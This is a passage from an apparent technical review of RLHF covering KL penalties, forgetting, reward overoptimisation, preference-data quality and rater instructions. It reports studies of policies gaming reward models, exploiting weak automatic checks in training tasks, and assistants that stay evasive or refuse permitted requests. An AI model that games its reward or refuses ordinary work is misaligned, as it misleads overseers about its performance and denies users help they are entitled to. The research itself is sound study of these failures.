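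A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests how this might work. It represented the model's behaviour as a probability curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training on samples from the target, as SFT does, stretched the new hump and took probability away from the old one. Training on the model's own samples, as RL does, moved the new hump into place and left the old one largely intact. RL also began to forget when the new hump had to move further. When the curve started with only one hump, RL forgot slightly more than SFT, so the result depends on the model having separate humps for old and new behaviour.

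Their measurements also complicate the link between drift and forgetting. Each cell below gives the KL divergence on the new task, then the average points lost on other tasks, where a negative number is a gain.

| Model and new task | SFT on its own earlier responses | SFT on a larger model's responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
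| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

GRPO drifted least and forgot least in every row. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the one that drifted further forgot less in four of the six rows. Across all the runs, the correlation between drift and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation, since KL values on Countdown are many times larger than on the other two. But pooling can't explain the four reversals, because they occur within single tasks.

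### Overoptimisation and early stopping

The penalty is also meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues found that it affected the quality of ordinary responses, even when the updates included pretraining text. Human raters gave poor scores to policies trained with β = 0 and β = 2, and the best scores to those trained with β at around 0.01 to 0.02.

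Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several values of the KL penalty coefficient β, and scored the results with a separate "gold" reward model. At any given KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same for every β. A larger β only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have.

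The penalty did raise the *proxy* reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the score the policy was trained on and the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore set β to zero in all their other experiments. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, so the policy was somewhat constrained even when β = 0.

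These findings may be compatible with the poor human ratings at β = 0, because a run of fixed length with no penalty can continue past the point where quality peaks. An earlier checkpoint from the same run might have done well. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run stopped halfway has about a quarter of the final KL. Early stopping also saves computation and removes the need for a reference model. But someone has to decide when to stop, and they can't use the proxy score for this because it keeps rising.

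A better reward model allows more drift before true quality falls. Gao and colleagues' curve for the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had smaller values of b, while a stayed nearly constant, so their curves peak at a larger d. With a good reward model, lowering β could well improve responses to training prompts. But the gold model scored only responses to prompts like InstructGPT's, so the curve can't show how the extra drift affects translation or reading comprehension.

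A tight limit on drift doesn't prevent every kind of exploitation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that policies with a smaller KL budget, like smaller models, relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Writing longer answers may raise the reward without requiring a large change to the policy.

### Rare but extreme errors

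A KL penalty can also fail completely, depending on how often the reward model makes extreme mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed errors, where they are still rare but less so.

Suppose, for example, that the chance that the reward model overrates one of the reference model's responses by more than t points is 1/t². One response in 10¹² is then overrated by at least a million points. Now suppose a policy gives such a response once in every 10,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average reward rises by at least 100 points, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.002 nats. Even at β = 2, the penalty is less than 0.01 points. Users gain nothing, because 9,999 responses in 10,000 are what the reference model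 would have given.

If the chance of such an error were e^(−t) instead, the reference model would almost never produce a response scored a million points too high. The same policy would then be about 100 nats from the reference model, and at β = 2 the 200-point penalty would exceed the gain.

Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. With light-tailed errors, the best policies become arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens. When they searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, the results were consistent with light tails, which is reassuring about this particular failure, but they warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails. The light-tailed result also describes ideal policies under the proof's assumptions, and real training can do worse, as it did in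 Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Training without a penalty

Many recent recipes with verifiable rewards, including GLM-5's, have no KL penalty. One reason, as Lambert notes, is that automatic checks are harder to exploit than reward models.

The formula for the best policy suggests a further reason. A pass-or-fail reward gives every passing response the same score, so as β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its failing responses removed and the relative odds of the passing ones unchanged. If the reference model passes with probability p, this policy's KL divergence from it is −log p. That is 0.69 nats for a problem the reference model solves half the time, and 4.6 nats for one it solves one time in a hundred.

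A learned reward rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so as β shrinks, the best policy approaches always giving the highest-scoring response. If that response has 200 tokens and the reference model gave each token a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 139 nats. A weak penalty therefore allows far more drift with a learned reward than is needed to maximize a pass-or-fail reward.

At β = 0 the objective gives the same score to every policy that always passes, however far it is from the reference model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, RL still converges to the nearest of these policies, because it learns by reweighting responses that the model already gives. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet the conditions of the proof. When Phan and colleagues trained a vision-language model only on reasoning, it lost 7% on a perception task,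 which suggests that RL's tendency to stay near the reference model offers limited protection.

The KL penalties that developers remove are often small. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of β with verifiable rewards and treats β = 1 as a stress test. Removing such a small penalty barely changes how often the best policy passes, but it removes some restraint on changes that the reward doesn't require.

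Long training runs can still collapse, and developers have ways to prevent this that don't involve β. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models of between 2 and 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, and their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. To improve stability, they used higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, more responses per prompt, and more reliable software for running the tasks. The more reliable software sometimes allowed a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps to train smoothly to 1,000. They also tested each run every 100 steps and reported the version that did best on one of their benchmarks, which is a form of early stopping.

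Their 9-billion-parameter model also improved on tasks outside its training set. Its score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on AIME competition maths. Part of the maths gain came from learning to use the terminal for geometry problems. These results show that such training can transfer, but not that the model kept all its earlier capabilities, because neither benchmark is close to the reading comprehension and translation tests on which InstructGPT did worse.

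The same project shows that automatic checks can be easy to exploit. A language model reviewed the training tasks and judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, while 10.9% gave away the answer. The model trained on repaired tasks scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks, compared with 59.8% for the model trained on the unrepaired ones. The argument that verifiable rewards make a KL penalty unnecessary therefore depends on how good the checks are. A larger β would not necessarily have helped here, because the trained model can exploit a shortcut with little drift if the reference model already takes it fairly often.

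### Raising or lowering β

Whether it makes sense to raise or lower the KL coefficient β can depend on which kind of capability loss a developer is worried about. Someone who wants to protect skills that RL might erase will tend to raise it. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses "alignment tax" only for skills that the model still has and no longer shows, and for some of these a lower β makes more sense. If SFT has taught the reference model not to show a skill, a strong KL penalty preserves that behavior, while a weaker one allows the reward to bring the skill out.

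On RTE without examples in the prompt, InstructGPT's largest PPO model scored 13 points above the SFT model, and a policy held very close to the SFT model would presumably have missed most of that gain. But on few-shot SQuADv2, the same PPO model scored 14 points below the SFT model, so staying closer to the SFT model on reading-comprehension prompts would have helped.

A single β applies to both cases, so changing it can reduce one loss and increase the other. Raising β also lowers the reward on the training prompts somewhat, which users may notice as less helpful answers.

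## How does the quality of preference data affect capability?

In RLHF, preference data reaches the policy only through the reward model, so flawed data harms a skill only if it distorts the reward model's scores. For example, one question in *RewardBench 2*, a test of reward models (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is an acute scalene triangle. One of the wrong answers analyses the angles in numbered steps, states that 80° is greater than 90°, and concludes that the triangle is obtuse.

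If the reward model scores that answer above the right one, RL trains the policy to reason the same way. Five properties of the preference data affect whether this happens:

| Property of the data | What can happen with the triangle question |
|---|---|
| Random label errors | Raters sometimes pick "obtuse" by mistake, so the gap between the two scores shrinks |
| Consistent biases | Raters favour long, tidy or agreeable answers, so "obtuse" may score higher |
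| Rater expertise | Raters who can't check the geometry go by how confident the answer sounds |
| Coverage of tasks | No comparisons involve maths, so the scores depend on what made chat responses good |
| Resemblance to the policy's responses | The comparisons contain other models' mistakes, so the reward model misses this one |

### Random label errors

The difference between two rewards represents the log odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. Suppose that raters who made no slips would prefer the acute answer 80% of the time. With enough data, the reward model would learn a gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Now flip 15% of the labels at random. The observed rate at which the acute answer wins is

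0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71,

and the gap falls to log(0.71/0.29) = 0.90.

If β is fixed and nobody rescales the rewards, this has the same effect on the pair as making β about 1.5 times larger, because the best policy depends on the reward divided by β. At β = 1, training still moves the policy in the right direction, but it multiplies the odds of the acute answer relative to the obtuse one by 2.4 instead of 4.

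The effect is stronger for pairs with a clear winner:

| True preference | Observed preference | True gap | Learned gap | Equivalent increase in β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 81.5% | 2.94 | 1.48 | 2.0 times |
| 99% | 84.3% | 4.60 | 1.68 | 2.7 times |

With 15% of labels flipped, the learned reward gap between two responses can't exceed log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, however bad the worse response is. Large gaps therefore shrink proportionally more than small ones, and rescaling the rewards can undo the average shrinkage but not this difference. As a result, a plain error like the one about 80° counts for less relative to small differences in taste.

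With random errors, measuring a nearly even preference to the same precision also takes about twice as many labels as it would without them. Using several raters for each pair reduces these errors. If three raters each independently choose the better answer 71% of the time, the majority chooses it 80% of the time.

InstructGPT's figures show how hard it is to tell how much error a dataset contains. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out raters with 69.6% accuracy, so most of what they learned wasn't specific to individual raters.

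InstructGPT's reward model predicted raters' choices 72.4% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Whether the model could have done much better depends on how the disagreements were distributed. If every pair was equally difficult and each rater picked the more popular response with probability q, two raters would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 72.6% then means that q is about 0.84, so a perfect reward model would predict a single rater's choice 84% of the time. If raters always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, the limit would be 72.6%. The reward model could therefore have been almost perfect or as much as 11 points short of the limit.

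High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels either, because two raters who are both fooled by the obtuse answer will agree with each other. A separate group of raters, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed with one another more often (77.3%) than the screened raters did.

### Consistent biases

Suppose raters like numbered steps so much that the steps add two points to the obtuse answer's score. The gap of 1.39 in favour of the right answer becomes 0.61 in favour of the wrong one, and raters choose the wrong answer 65% of the time. Training then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer relative to the right one by 1.8 at β = 1 and by about 460 at β = 0.1. This bias makes the policy worse at geometry, whereas random errors slow its improvement.

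The usual remedies for random errors don't correct this bias. With more comparisons, the reward model learns the bias more reliably, and a majority vote of three raters picks the wrong answer 72% of the time, compared with 65% for a single rater.

Rewarding agreement with the user can also reduce capability. If a user writes of an angle, "I think it's obtuse, is that right?", a rater who values courtesy may prefer the response that says yes. A policy trained on many such labels could get worse at geometry only when the user is mistaken, and a benchmark with neutrally worded questions would not show the loss.

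The way data is assembled can also introduce biases. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one in RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2* and long the most popular test of reward models. In its maths pairs, the correct response put its answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect one put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore score well by checking the format, and one trained on data with the same pattern would learn to reward the box.

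Language models used as raters have their own biases. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled the UltraFeedback dataset, favours its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly. UltraFeedback still gave the best results of the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared, so this bias needn't ruin a dataset.

Some bias comes from the reward model itself. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tulu, Llama and Qwen models and had them score eight models' responses to 977 prompts. The reward models from each family ranked that family's responses slightly higher than the other reward models did. Malik and colleagues still found this tendency when they separated the reward models by training data, so cleaner labels wouldn't remove all of it.

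A reward model can also give arbitrarily different scores to equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* tests this with requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores half a point more than "green", training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of "red" relative to "green" by about 150, so the policy stays accurate but loses variety.

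### Expertise and coverage

A rater who doesn't know what "obtuse" means can follow careful instructions and still choose the wrong answer. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA recruited specialists. Those who rated science and maths responses needed a relevant degree, those who rated code needed experience as software engineers, and those who rated responses in other languages had to be fluent in them. They could search the internet to check claims but couldn't use language models. More than 6,400 people took part.

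Between three and five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points. If five raters gave −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the method would keep the first three, average them and round the result to −2. This removes careless ratings, but it would also remove the ratings of 2 and 3 if the people who gave them were the only ones who had noticed an error in the first response.

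After this filtering, agreement measured by weighted Cohen's κ was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This can't be compared directly with InstructGPT's 72.6%, which is a different measure.

A reward model trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 points above the best earlier results on each. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and judge responses without being biased by style. The dataset was also more than four times as large as its predecessor and covered more tasks, so the gain can't be credited to expertise alone. Code made up 22% of it, languages other than English 20%, and science and maths 12%. Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts, so a reward model can learn little from the data about when to refuse.

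Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, improved existing comparisons. They collected 40 million from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking and filtering. In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels, using search engines to check facts and language models to run code. Language models then labelled many more pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts.

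The first stage had eight rounds, each aimed at the reward model's current weaknesses. For every human-verified pair that the reward model got wrong, the method retrieved up to eight similar pairs for labelling. For a pair it got right with confidence p, the method retrieved 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, so four at a confidence of 0.6 and one at 0.9. A reward model that preferred "obtuse" would get more geometry comparisons.

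The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without human checks. It kept a pair unchanged when the first-stage reward model confidently agreed with the label. This saves a lot of work, but a wrong label stays in the data if the reward model makes the same mistake.

The new data seems to have helped a lot. On *RewardBench 2*, the Skywork team's earlier reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.1, while the new one of the same size and family scored 84.1. The maths score rose from 62.8 to 77.6, and the factuality score from 69.9 to 84.6. Training settings may also have differed, but model size can't explain the gain. On the seven benchmarks Liu and colleagues used, their 1.7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 75.2, while the best earlier open model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

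Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tulu 3 8B SFT on two collections of comparisons, separately and together, and found that adding data can help with some tasks more than others. "Focus" measures whether a reward model can distinguish an answer to the question from an answer to a slightly different question.

| Training data | Factuality | Maths | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
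| Tulu, 270,000 pairs | 74.3 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 |
| Skywork, 80,000 pairs | 62.9 | 60.7 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 |

The combined data gave the best average across the benchmark's six areas but the lowest maths score. That score was 4.4 points below the Tulu result, a difference of only eight questions out of 183. The starting model mattered more for maths than the data did. A 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6, while one based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 69.9. Malik and colleagues note that Qwen's models are strong at maths. Preference labels may do little to help a reward model spot errors in a proof it can't follow.

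The kind of mistake in the data also matters. For the factuality test, Malik and colleagues took some false responses from models told to make subtle errors and others from models that erred unprompted. Reward models detected the unprompted errors less reliably. Preference data built from deliberate errors might therefore prepare a reward model poorly for the mistakes a policy makes on its own.

### Comparisons of the policy's own responses

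Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much the source of the compared responses matters. They used a strong reward model in place of human raters so that they would know the "true" reward of every response. They trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The compared responses came from that policy for some prompts and from UltraFeedback for the rest.

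| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

The last reward model would rank first in a test on UltraFeedback, but it is the worst at judging the policy's responses. Training on an even mix loses only two points on the policy's responses and does almost as well on UltraFeedback's.

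The last column measures how far apart the rewards are for responses that the policy is likely to give. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the policy calls the triangle acute half the time and obtuse the other half. A reward model that scores the answers 1 and 0 is perfectly accurate, and so is one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49. But the variance of the rewards is 0.25 with the first model and 0.0001 with the second, so the second gives the policy almost nothing to learn from.

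Razin and colleagues prove that the time RL needs to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. If every training prompt were like the triangle question, this minimum time would be about 14 times as long with the second reward model as with the first.

The experiments agreed with the theory. One reward model was perfectly accurate but had low variance, because its rewards were the true rewards squeezed closer together in the same order. Policies trained on it improved more slowly than those trained on less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the one built to be accurate with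 low variance, so the negative sign doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Reward model accuracy matters more in longer training, because an imperfect reward model eventually leads to overoptimisation. Policies trained with accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. This could help preserve old skills, since models that drift less tend to forget less. However, Razin and colleagues measured the simulated reward, not performance on other tasks.

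Many developers keep the comparisons up to date through iterative RLHF, repeatedly collecting new ones from the current policy and retraining the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can lead to a failure they call alignment collapse, because the policy determines what the reward model learns next. Once the policy has learned to exploit an error in the reward model, the next round of data comes mostly from overrated responses, and retraining on them can reinforce the error instead of correcting it.

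One approach treats RLHF as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then adapts. To account for this adaptation, the policy's objective would add a correction to the current reward for how each response will change the reward model. The correction lowers the value of responses that the reward model currently overrates. Standard algorithms such as PPO omit it because they treat the reward model as fixed.

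In a small simulation with a known true reward, standard training approached the best solution and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model could substantially improve standard training. This suggests better data isn't enough if the reward model can't fit it.

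Gauthier and colleagues also tested two versions of the correction on Llama-3.2-1B, using a language model to simulate the raters. Another language model compared the resulting policies' answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions. Excluding ties, the first version beat standard iterative RLHF in 63.2% of comparisons. But it used the simulated raters' true preferences to choose among the policy's responses, and real developers don't have access to those preferences.

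The more practical version estimates the reward model's errors from how its scores changed in the latest retraining. It won 54.6% of the comparisons that had a winner, or 52.5% of all 817 if each of the 374 ties counts as half a win. The experiment trained only the last layer of the reward model, and collapse is most likely when capacity is limited. It compared only versions of iterative RLHF, so it can't show that retraining the reward model is worse than leaving it fixed. It also didn't measure old skills.

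### Reward-model scores and retained skills

A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark doesn't always produce a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Liu and colleagues at Skywork later compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to more than 90 didn't reliably improve results on newer benchmarks.

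A reward model's score on *RewardBench 2* is a good predictor of how well it selects the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses to each question in seven benchmarks, then used each of 113 reward models to select the best one. The correlation between the reward models' *RewardBench 2* scores and the accuracy of their selections was 0.87. Selecting responses this way doesn't change the policy's weights, so it can't cause forgetting.

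They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same SFT model with PPO, and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. Unlike most work on preference data, this shows how the policy's skills change. The SFT model scored 54.1 before PPO. The table gives a selection. Its last two columns average different sets of tasks, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model's starting point and data | *RewardBench 2* | Picking the best of 16 | After PPO |
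|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, flipped Tulu labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, flipped Tulu labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

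The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking responses, yet it barely improved the policy in PPO training. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model having a different starting point from the policy, since reward models from the policy's own family did much better. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. The policy also did worse when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's comparisons, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. A developer may therefore get a worse policy by downloading the top-ranked reward model than by training a mediocre one from the policy's own starting point on prompts similar to those used in PPO.

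Reward models that met both conditions and scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on *RewardBench 2* all produced policies with average scores between 59.5 and 60.7. Once the reward model was reasonably good, greater accuracy added almost nothing to the policy's average. Ivison and colleagues had also found that reward models of differing accuracy gave similar results with PPO.

The last two rows fit the distinction between random errors and consistent ones. Guessing would score about 25 on *RewardBench 2*, so the reward model at 21.9 was close to chance, and the policy trained with it ended almost where it began. The reward model at 6.1 usually scored a wrong response above the correct one, and its policy lost 16 points. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so the final policies may have been worse.

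For most of the reward models, PPO raised the average, so there was no alignment tax by that measure. But Malik and colleagues had trouble extracting the models' answers on DROP, so they left out that benchmark, on which InstructGPT got worse.

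## What happens when raters put helpfulness first?

Raters often have to choose between a helpful response and a cautious one, so their instructions can affect which skills a model uses. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One response lists the combinations to avoid, and the other is only a refusal to discuss dangerous chemicals. If 70% of raters prefer the refusal, the reward model learns to score it 0.85 points higher. At β = 0.1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of refusing by about 4,800, so the model stops listing the combinations even though training hasn't removed that knowledge.

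Telling raters to put helpfulness first should reverse labels like these, which could reduce needless refusals and vague answers. It seems less likely to protect translation or reading comprehension, where one response is rarely more cautious than the other. Most of the evidence on rater instructions concerns refusals and evasive answers, not lost skills.

### InstructGPT's two sets of instructions

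OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. Raters there could still favour a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low, which ruled out areas such as medical and legal advice.

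Ouyang and colleagues say the evaluation order reflects what they really cared about. Using it in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which raised design problems that they left for later work. Different applications carry different risks, so a developer might need to adjust, after training, what the model refuses. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would refuse innocuous requests.

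Training made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones, most of which it followed. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. With neither instruction, the two were about equally toxic.

Ranking truthfulness below helpfulness doesn't seem to have made the model less truthful than GPT-3. On tasks that should draw only on a supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The two values may not conflict often. An invented fact makes a summary both less helpful and less truthful, so raters would give the same label whichever value they put first. Conflicts between helpfulness and avoiding harm may also have been uncommon, since raters marked only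 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as having sensitive content.

The ranking also didn't stop the model from hedging, as in its answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that a separate instruction to reward epistemic humility was partly to blame, and raters may have given it more weight than the ranking. Raters who put helpfulness first can still reward vague answers if they think caution is part of being helpful.

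The choice of raters may matter as well as their instructions. OpenAI selected people who were good at spotting sensitive content, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers. Raters less alert to harm might have produced a more compliant model with the same instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues didn't train a second model on labels collected under the evaluation order, and they wrote that the effect of different instructions needed more study. We therefore can't tell how much of InstructGPT's willingness to answer came from putting helpfulness first. This priority didn't prevent lost skills, though, since InstructGPT still got worse at reading comprehension. The opposite order might have increased this loss, reduced it or had no effect.

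### Evasive answers at Anthropic

Anthropic ran into the opposite problem, an assistant that was too cautious. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful response. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

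Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a model trained mainly on helpfulness that scored far below that on harmlessness usually preferred the more harmful response. For example, a detailed plan for robbing a bank is more helpful than a vague one, but also more harmful. Reward models trained on a mixture could do well on both, and larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions.

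Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that the assistant still often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. Anthropic's full dataset had about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so collecting more helpfulness data than harmlessness data doesn't guarantee a forthcoming assistant.

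The way Anthropic collected the harmlessness data may have contributed. Crowdworkers continued each conversation from the worse response, which steered it towards bad behaviour. The reward model therefore learned a lot about what to avoid and less about what a good reply to a hostile request looks like. Anthropic believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others have people mainly choose the better response. Evasive replies also have an advantage when raters judge only harm, because they contain little to object to.

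This evidence concerns refusals. Anthropic's larger models kept or improved their average benchmark scores after training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, so a model can become evasive without doing worse on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Written principles for harmlessness

Bai and colleagues tried to remove the evasiveness by replacing the human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgements, guided by about ten written principles. They started with a model trained by RLHF on helpfulness data alone. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, this model named an app that would do it. They then had the model criticise its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it. The new answer called this an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They used SFT to train a pretrained model on rewritten answers like this one.

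Next, the SFT model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the one that better satisfied a principle. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and the human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran RL as usual. They wanted an assistant that would still decline unethical requests but explain its objections.

In crowdworkers' comparisons of 52-billion-parameter models, the policies trained this way were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained with human harmlessness labels. But the experiment changed both the labeller and the labelling standard, so human raters who followed the same principles might have done just as well.

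In the evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. They say this is why harmlessness scores didn't differ more between the model trained only for helpfulness and the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. If so, a single instruction noticeably changed how safe one model looked relative to another. The instruction probably also favoured the new models, which Bai and colleagues had designed to be less evasive.

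### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

A rater who chooses between two responses has to weigh helpfulness against safety in a single judgement. Developers can instead score the two separately and combine the scores with a formula. Meta did this for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes how OpenAI built a safety score from explicit rules. Human raters need very specific instructions to judge refusals the same way. In one simplified example, for a request that the model should firmly refuse, a refusal with a short apology and a statement of inability scores 7 points. It loses a point for each undesirable feature, such as judgemental language, and scores 1 if it includes disallowed content.

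OpenAI's researchers used rankings like this to fit a safety function whose only inputs are such features of a response. They then combined its output with the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Suppose the helpfulness model gives working instructions for the wifi hack 3 points, a refusal with a lecture 0.2 and a short refusal 0. If the safety function subtracts 4 points for disallowed content and 1 for judgemental language, the totals become −1, −0.8 and 0, so the short refusal ranks first. A similar rule could penalise refusals of harmless requests, such as the question about cleaning products.

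OpenAI later moved away from rewarding refusals as such. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model to either comply or refuse makes it rely too much on how a request sounds. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same information sounded slightly more malicious.

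Their method, called safe-completions, gives each response a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

reward = h × s.

A response can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation. The invented scores below illustrate this with a request that the model can answer safely only in general terms. The last column shows the result of adding the scores instead.

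| Response | h | s | h × s | h + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Some detail that is borderline unsafe | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives a response with dangerous detail zero reward, however helpful it is, whereas adding them gives it almost as much reward as a bare refusal. For a harmless request, every reasonable response has a safety score of 1, so the multiplied reward equals the helpfulness score and a refusal gets almost no reward.

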